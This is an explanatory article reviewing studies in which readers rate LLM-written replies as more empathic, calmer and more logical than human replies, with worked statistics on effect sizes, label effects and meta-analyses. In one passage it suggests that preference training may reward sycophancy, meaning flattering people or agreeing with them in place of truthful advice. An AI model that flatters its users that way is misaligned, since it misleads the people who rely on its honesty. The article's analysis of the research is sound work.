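# Why AI-written replies are rated as more empathic and less angry than human ones, and what those ratings are worth

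## How researchers compare AI replies with human ones

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models (LLMs), which are programs that have learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. An LLM writes a reply by making that prediction repeatedly. Since 2023, psychologists and medical researchers have asked readers to compare LLM replies with human ones, usually without saying which is which. In most of these experiments, readers judge the AI's text more empathic. In studies of political messages, they also find the AI's text better informed, more logical and less angry.

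Researchers compare replies like the two in this invented example. Someone writes to a health forum that they have found a pea-sized lump behind one ear, are seeing a doctor on Thursday, and cannot stop reading about cancer. A physician on the forum replies, "Most likely a swollen gland. Keep the appointment. Go sooner if it grows fast or you get a fever." An LLM replies, "I'm sorry you're dealing with this. Finding a lump is frightening, and it makes sense that your mind has gone to the worst explanation. Lumps behind the ear are usually swollen glands or harmless cysts. Keep Thursday's appointment, and see someone sooner if the lump grows quickly or you develop a fever. Until then, it may help to step away from the search results."

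The medical advice is nearly the same in both replies, but the LLM's version also expresses sorrow, restates the problem and offers some validation, which means telling someone that their feelings are reasonable or normal. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found that roughly nine out of ten replies from the three models they first examined gave sympathy and validation first, then advice and information.

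The models in these studies start as base models, which are trained only to predict text. Developers usually then train them further to act as assistants, which makes them instruction-tuned models. Part of this further training is preference training, which makes a model produce the replies that raters prefer.

"Empathy" is the more troublesome word. "Everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees," the psychologist Mark Davis remarked in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* (2026). Many researchers work with three parts, which Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, set out and turned into statements for readers of relationship advice to agree or disagree with:

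- Cognitive empathy is understanding what someone feels. Readers judged whether the author seemed to detect the other person's emotional state.
- Emotional empathy is sharing the feeling. Here the statement was that the author seemed to experience similar emotions or situations.
- Motivational empathy is wanting to help, and readers judged whether the author seemed motivated to engage empathetically.

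The word "seemed" matters in all three statements because the studies measure perceived empathy, which is how empathic a reader judges a message to be. They don't measure what the writer felt, so an LLM can score well on the second statement without having any feelings to share.

### The blind comparison

*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews 23 studies. According to APS Observer's *Teaching* column (2026), researchers in the most common type of study collect AI and human responses to descriptions of people who need support, then have a separate group of people rate the responses.

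The best-known medical example is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). The researchers drew 195 exchanges at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where members post medical questions and volunteers with verified credentials answer. Each exchange included a physician's reply. To get an AI reply to compare with it, the researchers pasted the original question into a new ChatGPT session, so that no earlier question could affect the answer. They removed phrases that revealed the source, such as "I'm an artificial intelligence", put the two replies in random order and labelled them "response 1" and "response 2".

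Three clinicians, from a team of five who had all co-written the paper, then read each question with both replies. Each chose the better reply and scored both from 1 to 5, once for the quality of the information and once for "the empathy or bedside manner provided". The researchers averaged the three sets of scores.

These judgements do not always favour the same reply. One member of the forum had run into a metal bar and asked whether to see a doctor. The physician answered with only a list of warning signs, and the three evaluators rated this answer higher for quality, at 4.67 against 4.33 for the chatbot's. All three still preferred the chatbot's reply, which scored 4.67 for empathy against the physician's 2.33.

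Other teams use the same design but change its parts, most of all the choice of human writer. Ayers and colleagues used whatever replies busy volunteers had posted. Gueorguieva and colleagues used freelancers with a background in psychology in one study and top-rated Reddit comments of at least 100 words in another. Festor and colleagues reused texts that people and GPT-4 had written for the same assignment, advising a friend whose relationship might be ending. A finding that AI beats humans therefore always comes from comparing AI with particular people writing under particular conditions.

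Hiding the source can also fail. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), a comparison of answers to questions about medication, each of three evaluators recognised at least 69 of the 70 chatbot replies as AI-written. When readers can guess the source, their feelings about AI can affect their ratings, even in a study meant to be blind.

### Varying the writer and the label separately

Ratings of a message can depend on who wrote it (the source effect) and on who readers are told wrote it (the label effect). To measure both effects, researchers use a 2 × 2 design in which AI and human replies are each presented under an AI label and a human label. Two of the four conditions therefore use a deliberately false label.

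Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, did this with 65 of the questions from Ayers and colleagues. Each participant read one question and one reply, under a label that might or might not be true, and rated the reply from 1 to 5. The average empathy ratings were:

| | Readers told "physician" | Readers told "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot wrote the reply | 3.65 | 3.30 |
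| Physician wrote the reply | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Averaging along the rows shows that the chatbot's replies scored about 1.02 points higher than the physicians' (the source effect). Averaging down the columns shows that the same replies scored 0.30 points higher when readers believed a physician had written them (the label effect). The chatbot's lead was 1.07 points under the physician label and 0.97 under the chatbot label. The researchers found no statistically significant interaction, meaning no sign that the size of one effect depended on the other.

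If the researchers had run only the two honest conditions, they would have compared 3.30 with 2.58 and reported a lead of 0.72 for the chatbot. That figure is the source effect minus the label effect (1.02 − 0.30), but they could not have separated the two effects using those conditions alone. The same lead could equally have come from slightly better text and no prejudice against AI, or from much better text and strong prejudice.

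A blind comparison omits the label, which keeps the label's effect separate from the reply's but leaves it unmeasured. Other experiments vary only the label. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) compared ratings of medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human working with an AI. Readers found the advice labelled "human" more empathic than advice with either of the other labels. This kind of experiment isolates the label's effect but cannot show whether an AI or a person writes the better reply. Only the crossed design, which varies both the actual author and the label, can measure both effects and test whether they interact.

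Comparing ratings under different author labels works only if readers notice the label and believe it. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and analysed the 1,454 who passed an attention check, could name the stated author and could summarise the patient's question. In the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, 288 of 931 participants could not correctly recall their instructions, and among the rest the label had no significant effect on any rating. In the second experiment, the researchers repeated the label on every page and added an icon of a person or a robot, and the AI label then lowered ratings of overall quality and emotional empathy. So when a study finds no label effect, it may be only because readers paid little attention to the label.

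People can also suspect that a reply labelled as human was written with AI help. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) found that participants who suspected this felt less empathy in the reply, though nobody had suggested it to them.

### Who gives the ratings, and on what scale

Replies can be rated by recipients, who judge a reply to their own problem, or by onlookers, who judge a reply to someone else. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) used both in *AI can help people feel heard*. Participants described a difficult situation of their own and rated how heard the response made them feel, and outside raters judged the responses in a follow-up. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) relied on onlookers in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

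Onlookers are cheaper and easier to find, and most medical studies use them. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies and classed every rater in them as an observer. Some researchers try to narrow the gap between onlookers and patients, as Ruben and colleagues did by telling participants to imagine that they were the patient. But imagining a heart defect is very different from fearing that one has it, and Howcroft and colleagues caution that patients might have given different ratings.

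How empathy is measured also matters. Most studies ask a single question, such as how empathetic a reply is on a scale from 1 to 5. This is quick and easy to understand, but readers may interpret the question differently. A validated instrument uses several questions that researchers have tested beforehand. *Feeling heard* (2023), for example, started with 16 statements and used a Dutch population survey to choose which to keep. It then used a US survey to check whether the resulting scale gave consistent scores, agreed with measures of related concepts while staying distinct from others, and predicted the outcomes it should.

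The comparable instrument in medicine is the CARE scale (Consultation and Relational Empathy), which has ten items and a total score between 10 and 50. One of the 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed used it. Single questions have more random error than scales with several items, and this can hide a real difference. Festor and colleagues used one statement for each kind of empathy, and they acknowledge that they may have missed an effect for this reason.

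When lay readers rate the "quality" of the information in a reply, their scores measure how correct they believe it to be. Ruben and colleagues collected ratings of quality and trust, and left clinical correctness to later research.

### Reading the effect sizes

Studies use different rating scales, such as five-point or ten-point, so researchers convert the results to a common unit called the standardised mean difference. This is the gap between the average ratings of AI and human replies, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average. Papers label it d or SMD, or g when it includes a small correction for sample size.

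In the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, for instance, the AI's advice averaged 4.08 for cognitive empathy and the human advice averaged 3.56, a difference of 0.52 points. The standard deviations were 0.88 and 1.17, which combine to about 1.04. Dividing 0.52 by 1.04 gives an effect size of d = 0.50.

Such a number is easier to grasp as a contest. Pick one AI reply and one human reply at random: how often does the AI's score higher? Assume that both sets of ratings follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread. The difference between the two scores then also follows a normal distribution. Its average is d standard deviations, and its own spread is √2, or about 1.41, times as wide, because both scores vary. The chance that the AI's reply comes out ahead is therefore

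P(AI scores higher) = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a pooled estimate of g = 0.54, which Ong and colleagues derived from 19 effect sizes. Dividing 0.54 by 1.41 gives 0.38, and Φ(0.38) is about 0.65. This means a randomly chosen AI reply would be rated higher than a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the two sets were equally good. For health care, Howcroft and colleagues pooled 13 studies and found an effect of 0.87, which converts to 73%. They also describe 0.87 as roughly two points on a ten-point scale, which holds if the standard deviation is about 2.3 points. If the ratings vary less, 0.87 corresponds to a smaller gap.

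The choice of standard deviation can change the effect size considerably. When Ruben and colleagues repeated the original comparison with their own participants, the chatbot averaged 3.25 for empathy and the physicians 2.60. They report d = 0.56, which is the gap between those averages divided by the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences between the two replies. Dividing the same gap by the standard deviation of the ratings themselves, about 0.78, gives 0.83.

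Researchers who pool studies usually also report heterogeneity as I², the estimated share of variation among the results that reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Howcroft and colleagues report an I² of 97%, so their average of 0.87 is a poor guide to the result in any single clinic or forum.

### Four explanations for the ratings

Researchers disagree about why readers favour the AI's text. The most direct explanation is that the AI's messages are better because they contain more of the validation, paraphrase and patient attention that people recognise as empathy. Sceptics reply that the comparisons favour the AI, since they often set a long, polished AI answer against a few lines from a stranger in a hurry. Some psychologists and philosophers think neither point does much to settle the question, because empathy depends on the sender, and words that take a machine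 no effort or sacrifice cannot amount to it. Others point to preference training, which rewards models for whatever raters like. That may include sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering people instead of telling them the truth or giving them good advice.

More than one of these can be true at once, but they lead to different expectations about whether readers notice when a well-rated answer is wrong and whether such replies help the people who receive them.

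## How large the empathy advantage is and where it fails

Ayers and colleagues found that clinicians preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of 585 evaluations, three for each of 195 questions. The researchers had planned for about 200 exchanges, enough to detect a preference as slight as 55% to 45%. They collected the chatbot's replies on 22 and 23 December 2022, about three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had not developed for health care.

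For quality of information, 78.5% of the chatbot's replies had an average rating of at least 4 out of 5 ("good"), compared with 22.1% of the physicians' replies. For empathy, 45.1% of the chatbot's replies averaged at least 4 ("empathetic"), compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

The chatbot's share, 45.1%, is 9.8 times the physicians' 4.6%, which people often quote as "nearly ten times more empathetic". The ratio is so large mostly because the physicians' share is close to zero. More than half of the chatbot's replies were rated below "empathetic".

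Two of the published examples show how much the advantage varies. One person had splashed bleach in an eye and feared going blind. The physician's reply began "Sounds like you will be fine" and recommended flushing the eye and calling Poison Control. The chatbot opened with sympathy, explained how to rinse the eye for 15 minutes, and closed by saying that blindness was unlikely. The chatbot scored 4.67 for empathy and the physician 2.33. Another person described bleeding and a painful swelling. The chatbot began with a list of possible causes, including anal cancer, and scored 2.00. That was still higher than the physician's 1.33, given for a one-line reply naming a likely diagnosis.

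Members of the public recruited by Ruben and colleagues also rated the chatbot's replies as more empathic, but its lead on quality depends more on the questions. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, health professionals had sent in difficult questions about medication, and evaluators rated the physicians' information well above ChatGPT's.

### Crisis responders, therapists and palliative physicians

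Doctors answering strangers on Reddit for free are not the strongest competition for AI, so later researchers looked for people who were better at giving comfort or had more reason to try.

In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht ran four preregistered experiments, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. The 556 participants read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one response from a human and one from GPT-4. They rated both responses for compassion from 1 to 5, using three statements, and then picked the better one.

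For the first two experiments, the researchers recruited ten people online to answer ten accounts each, and a panel of seven students and research assistants selected the five most compassionate writers. For the other two, the responses came from five volunteers at the Distress Centres of Greater Toronto, who had trained to help callers in crisis. The researchers used every response GPT-4 produced.

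| Experiment | Participants | Human writers | Who knew the authors? | GPT-4 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | Selected laypeople | Nobody | 4.08 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 197 | Selected laypeople | About half | 4.06 | 3.60 |
| 3 | 247 | Crisis responders | About half | 4.08 | 3.47 |
| 4 | 58 | Crisis responders | Everyone | 3.91 | 3.41 |

GPT-4 led by roughly half a point each time. Telling participants who wrote each response more than halved the lead but did not remove it. In the second experiment, the lead was 0.65 points among participants who didn't know and 0.27 among those who did, compared with 0.83 and 0.38 in the third. Participants in the third experiment chose GPT-4's response over the crisis responder's 74% of the time without labels and 62% with them.

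The lead was also larger for bad experiences than for good ones in all four experiments. In the first, GPT-4 led by 0.85 points on bad experiences and 0.32 on good ones. Ovsyannikova and colleagues suggest that people associate compassion with suffering, and that sharing in someone's good news depends more on already knowing them.

The result against crisis responders is impressive, but it comes from only five responders, who normally help callers by telephone and here had to reply in writing without being able to ask questions. In an additional comparison, participants rated the selected laypeople's responses no less compassionate than the crisis responders'. Helpline training evidently gave little advantage in this writing task, so we can't infer from the experiment how GPT-4 would compare with the same volunteers on a call.

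Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *When ELIZA meets therapists*, gave the human writers more warning. They recruited 13 experts, mostly clinical psychologists, told them they would be competing with ChatGPT, and gave them a month to respond to nine short scenes from couple therapy. Each half of the group then voted for the best responses from the other half, and only the winners entered the comparison. The researchers gave ChatGPT, running GPT-4, a long prompt with definitions of empathy and other qualities of good therapy and instructions to optimise them. They also picked the best of its responses.

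A panel of 830 Americans rated the winning answers to 18 scenes on five statements, such as whether the response was "caring and understanding" and whether a good therapist would say it. Each statement was rated on a seven-point scale, so totals could range from 5 to 35. ChatGPT's answers averaged 27.72 and the therapists' averaged 26.12.

The therapists scored only 1.60 points lower, or about a third of a point on each seven-point statement. Hatch and colleagues describe this as a large difference, with d = 1.63, but that value requires a standard deviation of about one point, which is very narrow for a 30-point range. In another analysis, they report standard deviations of about 3.1 points for predicted ratings. Dividing by that figure would give a much smaller d of about 0.5.

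The panel's ratings differed far more according to who participants thought had written the answer. Participants identified authorship barely better than chance, getting 56.1% of the therapists' answers and 51.2% of ChatGPT's right. Yet answers they attributed to a therapist averaged 29.46, while those they attributed to ChatGPT averaged 23.78. Disliking an answer may also lead someone to conclude that a machine wrote it, which could explain part of this gap.

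Both of these teams used onlookers, but a study of people with cancer came closer to the intended audience. Each patient compared two short empathic statements about their illness, one by an AI and one by a palliative care physician, according to the copy of the trial registration at Syfrah (2025). Both writers received the same instructions. Veeva's *Patient preferences in empathetic communication by AI vs human authorship* lists an enrolment of 202 patients. Patients chose the AI's statements 72.4% of the time, according to the Center to Advance Palliative Care's *AI vs. Physician-Generated Empathic Statements in Cancer*, published in September 2026.

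The AI and physician statements had to be the same length, so length cannot explain this preference. The researchers point to the AI's uniformly positive language. But each patient judged only one pair of statements, so the result depends heavily on which physician wrote. The patients were also judging general statements about cancer rather than replies to something they had said.

### Three pooled estimates

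Three research teams have each combined results like these into a single figure. All three figures favour AI, but the largest is almost twice the smallest. The last column of the table converts d using Φ(d / √2).

| Review | What it compared | Results pooled | Pooled difference | AI reply scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI-Generated Empathy* | AI and human writers in many settings | 19 effect sizes | 0.54 | 65% |
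| Howcroft and colleagues | AI and health professionals, real patient questions | 13 studies | 0.87 | 73% |
| Richter and colleagues | AI and physicians | 4 studies | 1.02 | 76% |

Richter, Buszello and colleagues published the most recent of the three, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, in July 2026. *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses* pooled results from recent papers and preprints to produce the estimate of 0.54. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that all 19 of its effects favoured AI.

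The reviews differ partly because they compare chatbots with different kinds of human writers. Howcroft and colleagues included only comparisons with health professionals answering questions from actual patients, which excluded invented scenarios like those in the crisis-responder and couple-therapy experiments. Doctors often answer medical questions briefly and stick to the facts, so a chatbot can easily seem much warmer. There is less room for a difference when the human writers have been asked to be compassionate.

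Some of the individual averages fit this account. On five-point scales, physicians on a German website averaged 2.70 for empathy, compared with 4.18 for the AI replies. The Toronto crisis responders averaged 3.47 for compassion, compared with 4.08, and gastroenterologists answering questions about bowel disease averaged 3.95, compared with 3.98. The human averages vary by 1.25 points and the AI averages by 0.20, so nearly all the variation in the gap comes from the human replies. This is only suggestive, because the questions, the raters and the wording of the scales also differed. AI averages can vary too. GPT-3.5's replies to the Reddit questions averaged only 3.25 when the public rated them.

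The choice of model may also explain some of the variation. Howcroft and colleagues found a pooled difference of 1.03 for GPT-4 and 0.51 for GPT-3.5. The 95% confidence interval, the range of averages reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.71 to 1.35 for GPT-4 and −0.14 to 1.16 for GPT-3.5, which includes no advantage. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant (P = 0.16), so these results don't establish that GPT-4 writes more empathically. The GPT-3.5 figure comes from four studies, one of which found a strong preference for dermatologists. The other three found differences of 0.15, 0.79 and 1.91, and their simple average of 0.95 is close to GPT-4's result.

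The estimate of 1.02 deserves the least weight. Its confidence interval is wide, from 0.44 to 1.60, and Richter and colleagues are inconsistent about which four studies they pooled. Their methods section lists Ayers and colleagues, but their results section lists the bowel-disease study instead. Howcroft and colleagues calculated effect sizes of 1.44, 0.80 and 0.15 for the three studies on both lists. The simple average of all four is 1.08 if the fourth study is Ayers and colleagues, with an effect size of 1.91, but 0.60 if it is the bowel-disease study, with an effect size of about zero. Richter and colleagues also report the Reddit study's figure of 9.8 as an odds ratio, but it is a ratio of percentages, and the odds ratio would be about 17.

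Nor does the agreement between the two medical reviews count as independent confirmation, since the same three studies appear in both pools.

### How much the result varies

The results of the 13 studies that Howcroft and colleagues pooled range from −0.99, which clearly favors dermatologists, to 2.08, a very large lead for GPT-4 over hospital staff who answer patients' complaints. The confidence interval around the average, 0.54 to 1.20, shows how precisely the average is estimated, not how much the results vary. It gets narrower as researchers add studies, even if the results continue to vary as much.

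A prediction interval shows where the true result of a new, similar study would probably fall. It combines two sources of uncertainty: the variance between studies, written τ², and the standard error of the average, SE. The formula is

average ± t × √(τ² + SE²),

where t is a multiplier that depends on the number of studies. For the nine GPT-4 studies, Howcroft and colleagues report an average of 1.03 and a τ² of 0.19. The confidence interval implies an SE of about 0.16, and t for nine studies is about 2.36. The result is 1.03 ± 1.10, or roughly −0.1 to 2.1. So even with GPT-4, a new comparison could plausibly find a tie, or a gap twice the average.

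The often-quoted count of 13 wins in 15 studies also makes the evidence look more uniform than it is. In the pooled analysis, ten of the 13 studies have confidence intervals entirely above zero. The intervals for two others, on breast reconstruction and the autoimmune disease lupus, include zero. In the lupus study, the outcome depended on the language and on who was rating. Patients who read the answers in English rated GPT-4's 1.32 points higher than the rheumatologists' on a scale from 0 to 10. For patients who read them in Chinese, the gap was only 0.18 points, which could easily be chance.

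Howcroft and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be moderate in nine of their 15 studies and serious in the other six.

### Where people do as well or better

The two studies in which humans were rated more empathic both involved dermatologists. In the study by Reynolds and colleagues, physicians and laypeople read replies to patients' messages, some by dermatologists and some by GPT-3.5. The physicians rated the dermatologists' replies significantly more empathic. The laypeople also rated them higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

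In the other, Li and colleagues counted expressions of appreciation, acknowledgement and compassion in transcripts of online consultations, rather than asking readers for ratings. Dermatologists used more of these expressions in total than Med-PaLM 2, a Google model for answering medical questions, although the model used more expressions of compassion. Nobody had prompted the model to sound empathic, and a human expert checked its replies and could block unsafe ones. The counts don't show that patients, or anyone else, found the dermatologists more empathic.

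Skin complaints seem unlikely to be a special case. Whether the professional knew the patient may matter more. Howcroft and colleagues report that clinicians were answering their own patients, with access to their records and earlier care, in only two of the 15 studies. One was the study by Reynolds and colleagues. The other, by Small and colleagues, compared GPT-4's drafts with replies to messages in a hospital's patient portal. AI's advantage there was 0.48, less than half the average for GPT-4. A clinician who remembers the last appointment can mention it, which a chatbot that receives only the message can't do. Two studies are too few to establish that knowing the patient reduces AI's advantage, particularly as they used different models, but most of the other comparisons were designed so that the human had no such knowledge to use.

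Sometimes AI's lead in empathy ratings is so small that it hardly matters. Maida and colleagues asked 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis to rate answers from neurologists and GPT-3.5 on the CARE scale. GPT-3.5's answers scored 1.38 points higher, a standardised difference of 0.15 and the smallest lead among the pooled studies. This was the only one of those studies to use a validated scale, but it also covered just four common questions, so the scale may not explain the small lead.

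In intensive care, where a family may learn from a written explanation that someone is dying, AI had no clear lead. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, published in August 2026, compared explanations by physicians, by AI, and by physicians revising an AI draft. Thirty health professionals rated them for empathy. An estimated 43.0% of scores were 4 or more for physicians alone, compared with 42.1% for AI alone and 85.2% for the revised drafts. The physicians and the AI evidently each contributed something the other's text lacked. Studies that only compare AI with human writers leave out this combination, which is how many hospitals would prefer to use AI.

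### Which models the evidence covers

Most of these results describe models that are now old. All 13 studies in the main health-care analysis used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and the crisis responders and couple therapists were also compared with GPT-4. Models from other companies show the advantage too. Gueorguieva and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 answer 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Readers gave the three models average empathy scores of 4.18, 4.14 and 4.20, compared with 3.71 for freelancers with a background in psychology. The effect sizes ranged from 0.37 to 0.45, below all three pooled estimates. The freelancers' replies were at least as long as the models'.

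In the studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, versions of Claude, Gemini and the French chatbot Le Chat also scored above physicians for empathy, but not every LLM did. In a comparison of Chinese-language answers to questions about autism, ERNIE Bot, from the Chinese company Baidu, scored slightly below the physicians, while GPT-4 scored above them.

*Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, published in October 2026, is one of the few comparisons with more recent models. Assessors rated how far they agreed that replies to health questions on Reddit met ten criteria, including empathy. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro met nine of the criteria, including empathy, in more than 90% of judgements. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached that level on seven, which did not include empathy. Assessors disagreed that the reply was empathic in a significantly larger share of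 judgements for GPT-5 than for Gemini, although the difference was small.

Replies from Reddit users tagged as physicians did much worse. At least 45% of the judgements of their replies were negative on nine of the ten criteria, and they scored below both models on every criterion except citing references. Both models date from 2025, while the human replies came from the same kind of source that Ayers and colleagues used. The study therefore extends the original finding to newer AI but doesn't test it against stronger human writers.

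## Why AI messages come across as calmer and more logical

Most of the writers so far were comforting someone or answering a medical question. In political persuasion, the writer has to take a side, often on a subject that makes people angry. Readers still rate AI and human text differently, but the gaps are smaller and are more about calmness and reasoning than kindness.

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022. Participants rated their support for a policy on scales from 0 to 100 before and after reading one message. The first experiment was about a total ban on smoking in public places, and the second was about a ban on assault weapons. In both, the researchers randomly assigned each participant a message by an AI, a message by a person, an AI message that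 someone else had picked from five, or an unrelated text, such as one on the history of skiing. The third experiment covered four other policies, including a carbon tax, but had no human messages for comparison.

GPT-3 wrote 50 messages for the first experiment and GPT-3.5 wrote 50 for the second. The researchers gave the same instructions to people recruited online, collected 50 human messages on each policy, and promised $100 to whoever wrote the most persuasive one. They accepted only writers who already leaned towards the ban, and none of these writers were professional campaigners.

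After reading, participants in the first two experiments rated how well various descriptions fitted the author, again from 0 to 100. Four differences between the AI and human messages held up after the researchers corrected for the number of traits they had compared:

| Description of the author | AI minus human, in points | 95% confidence interval | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | −7.25 | −9.95 to −4.55 | −0.26 |
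| Logical | +3.47 | 1.33 to 5.61 | 0.16 |
| Well informed | +3.62 | 1.34 to 5.90 | 0.15 |
| Used vivid storytelling (second experiment only) | −9.44 | −12.46 to −6.42 | −0.39 |

The last column is converted from the published test statistics. For two groups of about equal size, d is roughly 2t / √df, where t is the difference divided by its standard error and df is close to the number of readers. For anger this gives 2 × 5.26 / √1629, or 0.26, so the writer of an AI message would seem less angry than the writer of a human one about 57% of the time. This difference is smaller than any of the three pooled estimates for empathy.

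The analysis may slightly overstate the certainty of even these modest figures. Each message had only about six readers in the first experiment and ten in the second, and the analysis appears to treat every reader's rating as an independent observation. A few unusually angry human writers could account for a good part of the gap in anger.

Readers did not rate the AI messages' authors as any warmer than the human authors. The researchers calculated that the data were about 24 times likelier if warmth was equal than if it differed, which is evidence of equal warmth and not just a failure to detect a difference. The contrast with the large empathy advantage in other studies makes sense given the task, since the models were arguing for a ban rather than replying to a distressed person.

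Feelings about AI can't explain the ratings either. In the second experiment, 94.4% of those who read an AI message thought a person or a group of people had written it, compared with 94.7% of those who read a human message, so readers essentially could not tell the two apart. The researchers registered that experiment on 5 December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release, and readers today would probably be more suspicious.

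The AI and human messages changed people's minds by similar, small amounts. Compared with the unrelated text, the AI messages raised support for the smoking ban by 3.62 points and the human messages raised it by 3.36. For the assault weapons ban, the AI messages raised support by 1.81 points and the human messages by 2.35. Neither difference between AI and human was statistically significant, but the confidence intervals allow for a lead of up to 2.12 points for the AI on smoking and 1.74 points for the humans on guns. Leads of that size would be large relative to effects of two to four points, though small on a 101-point scale.

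In an exploratory analysis, the AI messages worked slightly better the more people already favoured the policy, by about half a point for every ten points of initial support. The human messages showed no such pattern. These results give no sign that a calm, logical tone is best suited to winning over opponents.

### What readers may have been reacting to

Bai and colleagues ran the 200 messages from the first two experiments through Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that counts words in categories such as pronouns and turns some of the counts into scores from 0 to 100.

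| Measure | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Negations, such as "not" (% of words) | 0.78 | 1.93 |
| "I" and similar (% of words) | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| "They" and similar (% of words) | 1.00 | 1.83 |
| "We" and similar (% of words) | 2.57 | 1.47 |
| Analytic score | 82.82 | 58.85 |
| Authenticity score | 7.48 | 29.96 |
| Emotional tone score | 17.42 | 14.09 |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the one in emotional tone. The average human message contained about four negations and the average AI message about two. People referred to themselves roughly once per message, while the models did so only a few times across all 100 messages.

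A tone score below 50 means that negative words outweigh positive ones. Both the AI and human messages scored far below 50, as one would expect of arguments about smoking and guns. It is therefore puzzling that the AI messages came across as less angry, since their wording was about as negative.

A likely reason is that the tone score does not separate anger from grief or fear. In two invented examples about children's deaths, one writer says, "They don't care how many children die, and I will never accept that," and another says, "These weapons take children's lives every year, and together we can prevent more deaths." The first accuses someone, uses "I" to express personal offense and contains two negations, while the second blames only the weapons. Most readers would call the first writer angrier, and the pronouns and negations reflect that difference better than a count of unpleasant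 words does.

LIWC calculates the analytic score from small grammatical words. Articles and prepositions raise it, while pronouns, auxiliary verbs, adverbs, conjunctions and negations lower it. The AI's high score therefore already reflects its low counts of negations and some pronouns. The score measures an impersonal, noun-heavy style, common in reports and textbooks, and a message can score highly without containing a sound argument. Readers may well take this style as a sign of logic and knowledge.

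These explanations remain guesses, because the researchers compared the AI and human messages as groups. They did not report whether the messages with the most negations were also the ones whose authors seemed angriest. LIWC scores also may not match readers' impressions. The authenticity score, for example, favoured the human messages by a large margin (d = −1.38), but readers saw no significant difference in how authentic the authors were.

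### Why the mediation analysis cannot prove cause

If AI and human messages persuade equally well but make different impressions, they might be persuading people in different ways. Bai and colleagues explored this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate step. The estimate is a product:

indirect effect = (effect of AI authorship on perceived anger) × (change in support that goes with each point of perceived anger).

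Readers rated the author 7.25 points less angry when AI wrote the message, and the researchers estimated that this difference indirectly raised support for the policy by 0.28 points. That implies a change of about −0.039 points of support per point of anger (0.28 ÷ −7.25), so a reader who rated the author ten points angrier ended up about 0.4 points less supportive.

The first factor is trustworthy because chance alone decided who read an AI message. The second, perceived anger, was not randomly assigned, so it is only a correlation between two answers from the same people. Readers whom a message has already persuaded may judge its author more kindly and so give a lower rating for anger. Or another quality, such as clear writing, may make a message both more convincing and less irritating. Bai and colleagues urge caution about these results. A better test would randomly assign readers to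 an angry or a calm version of the same argument.

A plausible explanation for the tie, based on this analysis, is that the AI gains some support by sounding reasonable and loses about as much by sounding unoriginal. Perceived use of evidence, logic and calm each favoured the AI by about 0.3 to 0.4 points of support, while seeming unique and original favoured the human writers by 0.6 to 0.7. We can't simply add these figures up, because readers who find an author logical will often find them well informed too.

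### Emotion in the text itself

Readers in 2022 could not tell the AI's messages from human ones, but software usually can. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine LLMs imitate users of X, Bluesky and Reddit's politics forum by writing one-sentence replies to real posts. A classifier trained on the replies distinguished AI replies from human ones at least 85% of the time when the models had only a description of the user. After the researchers put much effort into making the replies more lifelike, the classifier was still right 70–80% of the time.

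To find out what distinguished the models' text from human writing, the researchers trained a second classifier on features that people can interpret, such as word length, emoji and toxicity (an automatic estimate of how abusive a text is). Toxicity was among the most useful features for nearly every model on all three platforms. It became even more useful on X and Reddit when the models were given samples of each user's writing to imitate.

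This ranking would look the same whether the models were too polite or too rude. Toxicity is also not quite the same as anger, since people can be furious in civil language.

Pagan and colleagues also found that text from base models was harder to detect than text from instruction-tuned ones. The cleanest comparison is between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Assistant training therefore seems to add some of the recognisable AI style, perhaps because raters prefer agreeable replies. But detectability depends on many features, from vocabulary to hashtags, so the result does not show that training removed anger in particular.

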